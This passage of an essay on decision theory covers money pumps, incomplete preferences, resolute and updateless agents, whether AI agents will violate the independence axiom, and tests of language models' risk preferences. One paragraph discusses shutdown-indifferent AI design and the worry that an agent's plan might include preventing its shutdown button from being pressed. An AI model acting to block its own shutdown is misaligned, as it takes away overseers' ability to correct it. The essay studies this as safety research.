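A risk-weighted agent never has this problem. Its rule gives every plan a score, so at least one plan in any finite set has the highest score.

The candidate could still use a weaker standard and choose any plan that no other plan covers. One plan beats another if the candidate prefers it, and covers the other if it also beats everything the other beats. Refusing everything covers paying $20, because it beats both paying and the associate post, the only plan that paying beats. Paying is the only covered plan, so a resolute candidate who picks one of the other three and keeps to it cannot lose the $20. The same method works in any finite tree, because covering has no cycles and so at least one plan is always uncovered. An updateless agent, which on Nesov's view makes only one choice, could use this method too.

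This standard protects a naive candidate less. If the dean offers trades from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full for $20, the candidate may set out to get the associate post and then accept the last trade. By then, the free full professorship, which covered the option of paying $20 for the same post, is no longer available.

So commitment does protect an agent with cyclic preferences from pumps, although the agent will always prefer some other plan to the one it follows. A more serious problem appears when the jobs become prizes in a lottery with three tickets:

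| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Full | Associate | Assistant |
| G2 | Associate | Assistant | Full |
| G3 | Assistant | Full | Associate |

Whichever ticket comes up, the candidate prefers G1's prize to G2's, G2's to G3's, and G3's to G1's. If the tickets are equally likely, each gamble offers a one-third chance of each job, so under reduction all three are the same lottery, and the candidate would have to prefer that lottery to itself. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses gambles of this kind to turn other failures of transitivity into cycles.

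An agent that ranks policies by the lotteries they produce therefore cannot have cyclic preferences between prizes and also always prefer the policy that does better in every state. The risk-weighted agent's rule violates independence but still favours that policy. This difference seems the best reason to reject cycles while allowing violations of independence.

Transitivity also rules out milder patterns. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair but still prefer three lumps to one. Suppose they would pay two cents to have three lumps instead of one, and that a one-cent difference in price breaks any tie. Their preferences then form a cycle, because they prefer one lump free to two lumps for a cent, two lumps for a cent to three for two cents, and three for two cents to one lump free.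 If a cent does not break the ties, the person seems more unable to compare the cups than indifferent between them.

### Options that the agent cannot compare

Suppose an agent cannot compare a holiday in Cardiff with one in Bangkok. It prefers the Cardiff holiday to the same holiday with $10 less in the budget, yet it has no preference between Bangkok and either version of Cardiff. If it were indifferent between the original Cardiff holiday and Bangkok, taking $10 out of the Cardiff budget would make it prefer Bangkok.

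In the standard money pump, the agent holds the Cardiff holiday and can exchange it for Bangkok. If it does, it can then exchange Bangkok for Cardiff with $10 less. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but an agent that makes both has lost $10. The exploiter can't rely on this, because the agent's preferences don't make it accept either offer.

The agent can eliminate the risk by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up Cardiff then keeps Bangkok. Thornley, who proposes this rule, argues that it never makes an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. The rule could force a choice against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be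 worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

This is much less demanding than keeping the million in the Allais tree, where the agent turns down a lottery it would prefer if it considered only what can still happen. It fits the reading of resoluteness on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice point, the agent drops every available plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it finds exactly as good as one it has dropped. If any of the remaining plans would also have passed this test earlier, it keeps only those. After exchanging Cardiff for Bangkok, it stays with Bangkok, because Cardiff with $10 less failed the test at the start, when the original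 Cardiff holiday was still available.

If there is no uncertainty, an agent that re-plans with this rule at every step can reach all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start, and no others. The result extends to chance events whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do after them. A sophisticated version of the rule works even when the probabilities do depend on those plans. The proofs assume that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so they do not cover the dean's candidate.

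In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell hold that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, and so never trades anchovy for mushroom or the reverse. Such an agent can miss a gain. If it could exchange Cardiff for Bangkok and then Bangkok for Cardiff plus $10, it would refuse the first exchange and never get the $10.

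Under Petersen's rule, keeping the original Cardiff holiday is unacceptable from the start, because another plan leads to the same holiday with more money. The agent makes the first exchange and ends up with either Bangkok or Cardiff with the extra money. The missed gain therefore comes from considering one trade at a time, which an agent with incomplete preferences does not have to do.

### Is a refused option a sunk cost?

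*Money-Pump Arguments* has a stronger pump for incomplete preferences. It relies on a principle of precaution: do not pass up an option if continuing could lead, through permissible choices, to something worse and could not lead to anything better. Suppose the agent holds the Cardiff holiday, and differences of up to $20 do not settle its comparison with Bangkok. It knows that it will get these offers, each one only if it refuses those before:

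1. Pay $10 to end the offers.
2. Pay $20 to end the offers.
3. Exchange Cardiff for Bangkok.
4. Exchange Cardiff for Bangkok with $10 less.

At offer 4, the agent may choose either holiday. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to Bangkok with $10 less, and could not lead to anything it prefers to Bangkok, so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it may then either pay $20 or continue and get Bangkok. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost it $20, and could not lead to anything it prefers to Cardiff with $10 less, so it pays the $10 at offer 1.

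An agent that remembers what it has refused avoids losing money this way. Once it has turned down Bangkok, it will not take Bangkok with $10 less, so it can refuse all four offers and keep Cardiff for free.

Gustafsson objects that a refused option is a sunk cost. At offer 4, the full Bangkok holiday is no longer available. The agent's only reason to avoid the cheaper one was that it could have had the full one. That reason no longer applies, so accepting would not be irrational.

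This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* the agent to follow the rule. But the agent can still follow it, since refusing offer 4 is also permissible, and an agent that reliably refuses never pays. The book replies that whether an earlier step is rational cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so precaution applies even if the agent is certain of its later choice. That is hard to accept as advice to an agent that knows it will not make the bad exchange. Thornley asks how capable artificial agents will behave, and for that question it is enough that they can follow the rule.

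The rule gives up separability. In a fresh choice between a Bangkok holiday and a Cardiff holiday with $10 less, the agent may take either, but if it has already turned down the original Cardiff holiday, it must take Bangkok. Hammond's theorem, which derives a complete ranking from behaviour that ignores the past, therefore does not apply to this agent.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that, contrary to one worry, an agent can keep honouring its past refusals without gradually coming to act as though its preferences were fully complete. Suppose the agent can compare Cardiff holidays with each other by budget, and Bangkok holidays likewise, but can't compare a holiday in one city with a holiday in the other. However many unforeseen options turn up, honouring past refusals never settles the choice between the best-funded Cardiff holiday and the best-funded Bangkok one.

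Petersen's interest in this comes from Thornley's proposal for AI systems that have no preference about when they shut down, and so would not give anything up to prevent shutdown. A commenter objected that an agent that has settled on one acceptable plan will act from then on as though its preferences were complete, and that its plan might include preventing the shutdown button from being pressed. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

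### What the theorems show

Writers on AI risk have often appealed to "coherence theorems". These supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they usually cite and found that none of them shows this:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with a utility function, and do not mention dominated strategies.
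- Dutch book arguments show that certain beliefs expose an agent to sure losses, but they do not constrain its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Money pumps connect the axioms with losses only under further assumptions, such as separability. Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and one proved a small theorem about exploitation. If an agent puts a price on every switch between two states of the world, and no series of switches can make it pay to return to where it began, its strict preferences are transitive. But an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences, so the theorem supports Thornley on completeness.

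Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and full independence assume it. His arguments against cyclic preferences and against reversed preferences, as in the Allais choices, don't assume completeness. An agent that has incomplete preferences and decides again at every step can therefore still be exploited by the money pumps those arguments use.

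### Dropping ordering instead of independence

Completeness and transitivity together make preferences an ordering. Most theories that allow the Allais choices keep the ordering and give up independence. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued for keeping independence and giving up ordering instead. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, the argument is that giving up independence makes an agent's sequential choices incoherent in a way that the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up ordering, avoids. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) identifies the main issue as how the agent models its future choices between options it will find equally good.

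In the first Allais tree, the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between ℓ and a sure prize of utility 1.653 once it has drawn a low ticket. Before the draw, it assigns 0.9901 to a tree that gives ℓ after a low ticket and $1 million otherwise, and 1.0079 to the same tree with the sure prize in place of ℓ. It ranks a sure $1 million above the tree with ℓ but below the tree with the sure prize. Replacing ℓ with a prize that the agent will find exactly as good after a low ticket therefore reverses its choice.

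Levi's agent may have several utility functions and can choose any option that is best according to at least one of them. It finds two lotteries equally good only if every function gives them the same expected utility. Substituting one for the other therefore doesn't change the expected utility of the whole tree under any function, so no reversal occurs.

Levi's agent can still lose money in the holiday example. If Cardiff scores much higher than Bangkok on one of the agent's functions and much lower on another, "Cardiff with $10 less" is not best on either function at the start. Once the agent has exchanged Cardiff for Bangkok, "Cardiff with $10 less" is best on the first function, so the agent may choose it and lose $10.

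Seidenfeld's comparison also assumes that the agent judges ℓ and the sure prize in isolation after the draw. An agent that uses Machina's formula still scores them at 0.9901 and 1.0079, so it is not indifferent between them, and substituting one for the other matters. The argument therefore gives a re-deciding agent good reason to prefer Levi's theory, but it does not count against an agent that has given up separability. In the same issue, McClennen defended giving up independence, while Hammond opposed weakening either axiom.

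### Paying a fixed price for a tiny chance

Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept even the smallest chance of death to get the second bar. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an exploiter who offers to remove a small risk of death for a fixed fee, such as $10. The person pays whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion. In the opposite case, an agent pays $10 for any chance of a wonderful prize, however small, so the exploiter collects the money and almost never has to provide the prize.

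The book regards these as only near-pumps, because the person who pays gets a slightly better chance of survival. In the rare case where the risk would have been fatal, the $10 saved their life. The principle against paying for what one could have kept for free does not cover this, so the book adds another principle, against paying a fixed amount when the chance of getting anything for it is arbitrarily small. It accepts that this added principle may be less plausible.

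One reply is that the fee is reasonable if survival matters infinitely more than money. The book answers that the person should then pay any finite sum to remove any risk of death, however tiny, and it calls this fanatical. Most people would agree, but this is a judgment about which values are sensible, and someone with those values could accept the consequence.

Planning ahead doesn't affect this dispute, because each near-pump contains a single choice and the agent has no later choice to predict or bind. The argument relies on the other three axioms, which the book defends with separability, but its final step requires neither separability nor working backwards.

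An agent that puts survival first also doesn't need commitment to carry out its plans. If it uses expected money only to choose between options with the same chance of survival, it resembles Hammond's agent with three outcomes, which violates continuity but can decide again at each step and still do what it planned.

Without continuity, an agent that can randomise may have no best choice. For example, a mother might insist that Benjamin have some chance of the treat but otherwise want Abigail to get it. Giving him a 1% chance is better than none, a 0.1% chance is better still, and however small a chance she picks, a smaller one would be better. She has this problem whether she chooses the odds in advance or on the spot.

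## Whether AI agents that can commit should be expected to violate independence

Resolute choice shows that an agent that can commit can violate independence safely. But commitment does not by itself produce violations, because an updateless agent can maximise expected utility and satisfy all four axioms. Whether commitment makes violations likely is harder to settle, and depends on what shapes an AI agent's preferences.

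### The argument from exploitation

Many writers on AI expect capable systems to maximise expected utility, for reasons that go back to work by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose abilities are at least roughly comparable to a human's, will not be exploitable in this way.
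- Knowing that such a system acts as though it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The second premise rests on the effort that goes into making AI systems competent. Developers work on competence directly, weak systems lose out in the market, and AI helps improve later systems. If being exploitable is a form of incompetence, this effort should remove it.

Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. If an agent can commit, the premise also fails for independence, because the money pumps for that axiom rely on separability.

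Bales also doubts the second premise. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences cyclic. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, so the danger of exploitation is presumably small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

A money pump endangers an AI system only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. A system that satisfied the axioms would still be vulnerable to fraud, threats and better-informed traders. Developers might do more good by improving its grasp of finance than by making it satisfy the axioms. But Bales accepts that an adversary with access to a system's source code could make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

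Bales also argues that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. But a resolute agent that violates independence can need even more computation, because it may have to compare every plan in a decision tree, while an expected utility maximiser can work backwards. Limited computing power is therefore a reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility approximately, at least in large trees.

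Bales thinks a weaker forecast still holds, namely that the danger of exploitation may push AI systems towards expected utility in the situations they are most likely to meet, especially where someone might really exploit them. This is reasonable for agents that decide afresh at each step. But an agent that can commit can also protect itself by keeping to its plans, and the danger of exploitation gives it no reason to prefer one protection to the other.

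### Agents that modify themselves

Garrabrant used the same kind of reasoning to reach a different forecast. Asked in 2022 whether he expected machine learning systems to be updateless, he answered that they probably would not be when people lose all control of AI. But he thought that systems able to inspect and easily modify themselves might quickly settle on a decision procedure they would choose to keep, and that this procedure would be updateless. Such systems might not develop a utility function, since the usual arguments for having one presuppose updating.

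An agent that expects to meet predictors like Omega has a reason to modify itself so that it will pay. But it has no such reason to set aside what it already knows, so if it modifies itself today, it may become updateless only about what it learns afterwards.

Whether self-modification would remove violations of independence is a separate question. Suppose the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² is about to face the first Allais tree and can choose its successor. An unchanged successor would swap after a low ticket, and so would an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. A resolute successor with the same r would keep the million, which is what the agent prefers before the draw, so the agent would choose the resolute successor.

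Self-modification here repairs the agent's ability to follow its plans without changing its attitude to risk. Bales similarly argues that an agent with cyclic preferences may not want a successor that satisfies transitivity, because the successor would pay for things the agent does not want. So an agent that already violates independence may have reason to keep violating it, but this does not explain why it would have violated it in the first place.

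### Rules that recommend their own replacement

An agent that does not know which choice it will face can leave instructions for every possible one. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, imagine someone instructing a stockbroker. The instructions form a picking strategy, which names one option for each possible choice, and the person ranks these strategies by the same rule they use for ordinary choices. The rule undermines itself if it ranks a strategy that violates it above every strategy that follows it.

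The first Allais tree is an example if its draw decides whether the broker will face the choice between $1 million and ℓ. The risk-weighted client tells the broker to keep the million, but would take ℓ if choosing in person. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, given mild assumptions about ties, every failure of independence produces a case like this. Expected utility theory never undermines itself in an ordinary environment, because the plans it recommends agree with the acts it recommends.

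A defender can reply that nobody is likely to face exactly those odds, so Pettigrew and colleagues also considered agents with much wider uncertainty, who would face two options with randomly drawn utilities. For each function r(p) = pᵏ they tried, with k between 0.5 and 2 other than 1, the agent preferred a strategy that followed the risk-weighted rule with a different k from its own.

Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, gives a simple example with a tennis match. Verity thinks that Paolini has a one-third chance of winning. Someone will offer her a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, but she does not yet know the price. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10, her utility is linear in money and r(p) = p². Once she knows the price, she will buy if it is below 10 × (1/3)², or £1.11. Before she knows it, a policy of buying at any price below c pounds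 scores

−c²/18 + c³/1,350.

This is negative for every c up to 10, so by her own rule her best policy is never to buy. Buying below £1.11 scores −0.07. From the earlier viewpoint, buying at a low price and winning is unlikely, and squaring that small probability gives it almost no weight, while small chances of a loss get about twice their usual weight. Verity would therefore rather have someone who never bets choose for her.

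Other environments favour the rule. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Paolini has an even chance of winning, and the agent is offered two bets in turn, each costing £1 and paying £3 if it wins. The first bet is on Paolini to win. The second is equally likely to be on her to win again or on her to lose, and if it is on her to lose, taking both bets guarantees a £1 profit. With r(p) = p³, the agent refuses each bet when it judges it alone, and so sometimes passes up a sure £1. But it also ranks refusing both as the best strategy, with a score of 0. The closest alternative, taking the first bet and then the second only if it is on Paolini to lose, scores −0.14. With r(p) = p², that alternative scores 0.19, and the agent would prefer it to refusing everything.

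Defenders could say that their rule was meant only for ordinary choices, not for choosing strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a universal theory, and that every choice between strategies has the same structure as some ordinary choice. Defenders could also change how the agent updates its beliefs, so that it will later want to do what the best strategy prescribes. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this works but consider it a major concession.

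A resolute agent can reply more easily, because it applies its rule once, to whole strategies, and then carries out the strategy the rule ranks highest. The result is a serious problem for an AI agent that decides afresh each time and can modify itself, because its own rule recommends that it do so. For an agent that can already commit, the result mostly raises the question of which strategy it will choose.

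### Why a committed agent may show no violation

For the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², the best policy always maximises an ordinary expected utility as well. Let G be a policy's chance of reaching at least a given level of utility, and let G\* be the best policy's chance of reaching the same level. The score of a policy adds up G² times the size of each step in utility, starting from the lowest level that any policy could produce. Since (G − G\*)² is never negative,

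G² ≥ (G\*)² + 2G\*(G − G\*).

The policy with the highest risk-weighted score also maximises the expected value of a new utility function, in which each step is 2G\* times its old size. This expected value weights each step by the plain probability G. If another policy had a higher expected value, then by the inequality it would also have a higher risk-weighted score, which is impossible. The same argument works for any smooth r that curves upward, with the slope of r at G\* in place of 2G\*.

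The agent that commits before a coin decides which Allais pair it will face does best by choosing P1 and P2, which gives it a 0.555 chance of $1 million and no chance of $5 million. Under the new utilities, 0 for nothing and 1.11 for either prize, P1 beats Q1 and P2 beats Q2. In an ordinary environment, expected utility is a sum over branches, so all the choices in a single policy fit the same utility function.

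The violation appears only when we compare policies that the agent adopted for different situations. The new utilities are 0, 2 and 2 if the agent plans for the first Allais tree alone, and 0, 0.2 and 0.4 if it plans for the second alone. McClennen's agent makes a new plan for each tree, so it will show the Allais pattern, but an updateless agent that chose one policy for everything it might ever meet would not.

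Garrabrant may be right that such an agent need not start with a utility function, but if it is cautious in this way, it will act as though it had one. This argument applies only to violations of independence that come from caution. A utility function fitted to the choices of the mother with one treat would make her indifferent between the children, which is consistent with her tossing a coin but doesn't explain why she insists on it.

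### Many small gambles

An agent that faces many gambles can also come close to maximizing expected utility. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, takes a utility scale as given and considers n gambles that do not affect each other. Each has an average gain of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. The agent never values a gamble above its average, and values it close to its average if the spread is small enough relative to that average.

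The whole package of n gambles has a mean of at least nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. When n is large enough, the standard deviation is tiny relative to the mean, so the package is worth nearly its mean to the agent. Turning down more than a small share of the expected gain would then leave the agent worse off, so it must accept almost all of the gambles. Armstrong reaches this result without assuming the independence axiom.

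Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money can bet on a fair coin, winning $200 or losing $100. One bet scores −25, so the agent refuses it. Two bets taken together score −12.5 and three score 9.4. A hundred bets score about 4,150, compared with an average gain of $5,000.

The agent gets this benefit only if it evaluates the bets as a package. An agent that decides again at each bet treats its past winnings as settled, so it refuses the hundredth bet, which scores −25 by itself. If it has foresight, it knows it will refuse that bet, so it refuses the ninety-ninth for the same reason, and so on back to the first, and it takes none of them. Here commitment makes a cautious agent behave more like an expected utility maximiser.

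*On The Independence Axiom* objects that gains often multiply rather than add, and that the growth rate then matters more than the average. This is a good objection to using money as the utility scale. But gains that multiply wealth add to its logarithm, so Armstrong's argument can still apply if the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The objection changes which utility function the agent's behaviour approaches.

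The assumption that the gambles do not affect each other is a bigger problem for AI agents. If a hundred copies of a system all make the example bet on the same coin toss, the combined bet wins $20,000 or loses $10,000 and scores −2,500. Copies that share a program may also make the same mistakes, so having many of them does not guarantee that their risks average out.

### Which agents come out ahead

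We could also make a forecast by asking which kind of agent would end up with the most resources in a competitive market. The answer depends on how we measure success. Suppose two agents each start with $1 and play 100 rounds of the bet that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. One stakes everything each round, which maximises its expected wealth. The other stakes a quarter of its wealth each round, which maximises its growth rate.

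| Stake | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $131.50 | $0.005 |
| A quarter | $3.46 | $1.86 |

If the two agents bet on the same coin tosses, the one that stakes a quarter of its wealth ends up richer about 96% of the time, but the other has the higher average wealth because of a few enormous wins. Both maximise expected utility, since the first has utility logarithmic in wealth and the second has utility linear in wealth. Neither measure of success therefore favours violating independence.

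Some measures of success, such as having the highest median result, would lead an agent to violate independence. By that measure, a 60% chance of $5 beats a sure $3, because its median is $5. But if both options first carry a 40% chance of ending with nothing, the chance of $5 falls to 36% and its median falls to zero, while the other option still has a median of $3. Adding the same risk to both options has reversed their ranking, which independence rules out. Over a long series of compounding bets, though, maximising the median and maximising the growth rate lead to nearly the same stakes.

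Training matters more directly for current AI agents. Standard reinforcement learning rewards a high expected return, which favours independence in situations like those the agent trained on. Scoring a policy by its worst runs favours one kind of violation. An agent that serves several people can also violate independence if its designers want it to give everyone a fair chance, although the parties can avoid this by tossing a coin before they build the agent.

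In all these cases, the pressure to violate independence comes from the agent's objective and would exist even if the agent could not commit. Commitment reduces the disadvantages of having such an objective. This is a reason to expect somewhat more violations among agents that can commit than among equally capable agents that cannot, but it does not make violations likely overall.

### What studies of language models have measured

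Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms on small open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. They tested completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in a different order the second time. For continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether adding the same part to both options reversed the model's choice. The models complied with the axioms more when they generated a chain of reasoning before answering.

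The independence result is weak evidence about the models' attitudes to risk, because the models were instructed to maximise their monetary gain. In the published example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Any agent that prefers more money to less should choose the first, including one that makes the Allais choices. A wrong answer is therefore a sign of confusion, and a model could score perfectly and still have a preference that violates independence.

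Tak and colleagues also offered choices between a sure amount and a gamble without stating a goal, using 320 combinations of amounts and odds. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff passed the sure amount. The weights it gave to probabilities were close to the probabilities themselves. This is better evidence that the model nearly satisfies independence, though only for simple gambles with a single prize.

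When a prompt told the model to act as though it were afraid, it almost stopped gambling, and its fitted weighting curve bent sharply, much like r(p) = p². But we cannot tell from gambles with a single prize whether a model weights probabilities in this way or just has a curved utility function. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, and so does an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the money.

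A change in the common part separates them. Suppose a fair coin pays $100 on heads and leads to the same choice on tails.

| Agent | Plan to take $26 | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, square root of money | 7.55 | 7.50 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², linear utility | 44.50 | 56.25 |

The expected utility maximiser still plans to take the $26, but the risk-weighted agent now plans to gamble. Researchers would need pairs of choices like this to test whether prompts that express fear make a model violate independence.

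The models also strongly preferred a bet on an urn with equal numbers of two colours to a bet on an urn with unknown proportions. In Tak and colleagues' example, both bets win on red. Choosing the known urn is consistent with expected utility if the model expects fewer red balls in the other one. The model would violate Savage's sure-thing principle if it also preferred the known urn when betting on the other colour.

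Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a wider range of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 18 open and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of them. Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, and the largest had cycles in under 1% of sampled triples. These results concern completeness and transitivity, not independence.

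Mazeika and colleagues also define a property for lotteries, which is that a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its outcomes. They estimate utilities from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and this scale may differ from the one that governs its choices between lotteries, so a model could lack the property and still satisfy independence. Suppose the estimated utilities of three outcomes are 0, 1 and 4, and the model finds the middle outcome as good as an even chance of the other two. The lottery then has a utility of 1, although the average is 2. Taking the square root of each outcome's utility gives 0, 1 and 2, and on that scale the model's choice fits expected utility.

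*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between portfolios. Most had almost complete preferences, and all of them respected stochastic dominance, which means preferring a portfolio with a better chance of reaching any given payoff. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is different from the independence axiom and requires that a third option make no difference to the choice between two others. The largest violations came from models that tended to choose an option because of its label or position, which is an inconsistency rather than an attitude to risk. Gemma 4, for example, scored 0.122 on this axiom and zero on a test of whether it treated identical portfolios alike.

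*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) looks for a similar difference using the St. Petersburg game, a gamble that has an infinite average payoff but that people will pay only a limited amount to play. It tests whether a model that makes a humanlike bid also evaluates risk coherently when the game's structure changes.

### Telling noise from a stable preference

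Language models often give different answers to the same question, and random answers can look like violations of independence. This mistake is especially likely with the scaled-down variant of the Allais choices, known as the common ratio effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) reports that 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect. It also shows that the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices are partly random.

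Suppose an expected utility maximiser makes random mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. It chooses the safer option 90% of the time in the first pair. In the second pair, the chances of winning are a quarter as large, and so is the difference in expected utility. Under a standard model of random errors, the agent then chooses the safer option 63% of the time. It makes the Allais-type choices, safe and then risky, in 33% of pairs of answers, and the opposite choices in 6%. A researcher who compared these two figures might wrongly conclude that the agent violates independence.

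Asking each question many times helps distinguish this agent from one with a stable Allais-type preference. This agent still chooses the safer option more than half the time in both pairs, while the other would usually choose the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other. Even a stable reversal may be a small departure from independence. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that changing the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile typical common-ratio choices with an approximate form of independence.

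Repeated single choices still cannot show whether a model would keep to a plan. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested language models on choices that unfold across a decision tree. The first Allais tree would make a suitable test, with the following predictions for agents that have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and, where they are risk-weighted, r(p) = p²:

| Agent | Single draw | Plan | After a low ticket | Pays 0.005 to have to keep the million |
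|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Q1 | Swap | Swap | No |
| Risk-weighted, naive | P1 | Keep | Swap | No |
| Risk-weighted, sophisticated | P1 | Swap | Swap | Yes |
| Risk-weighted, resolute | P1 | Keep | Keep | No |

Researchers should change the amounts and the story in the Allais choices, because models have probably read many discussions of the originals. They also need to vary whether the model can see its earlier plan, because a model that can see its plan and keeps the million may only be following instructions.

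Researchers could distinguish resolute from updateless models by describing the lottery only after the draw. A resolute model would then have no plan to follow and would swap, while an updateless one might still keep the million. But if the updateless model's policy also covered many other situations, its choices might all fit a single utility function, and the test could miss its violation of independence.
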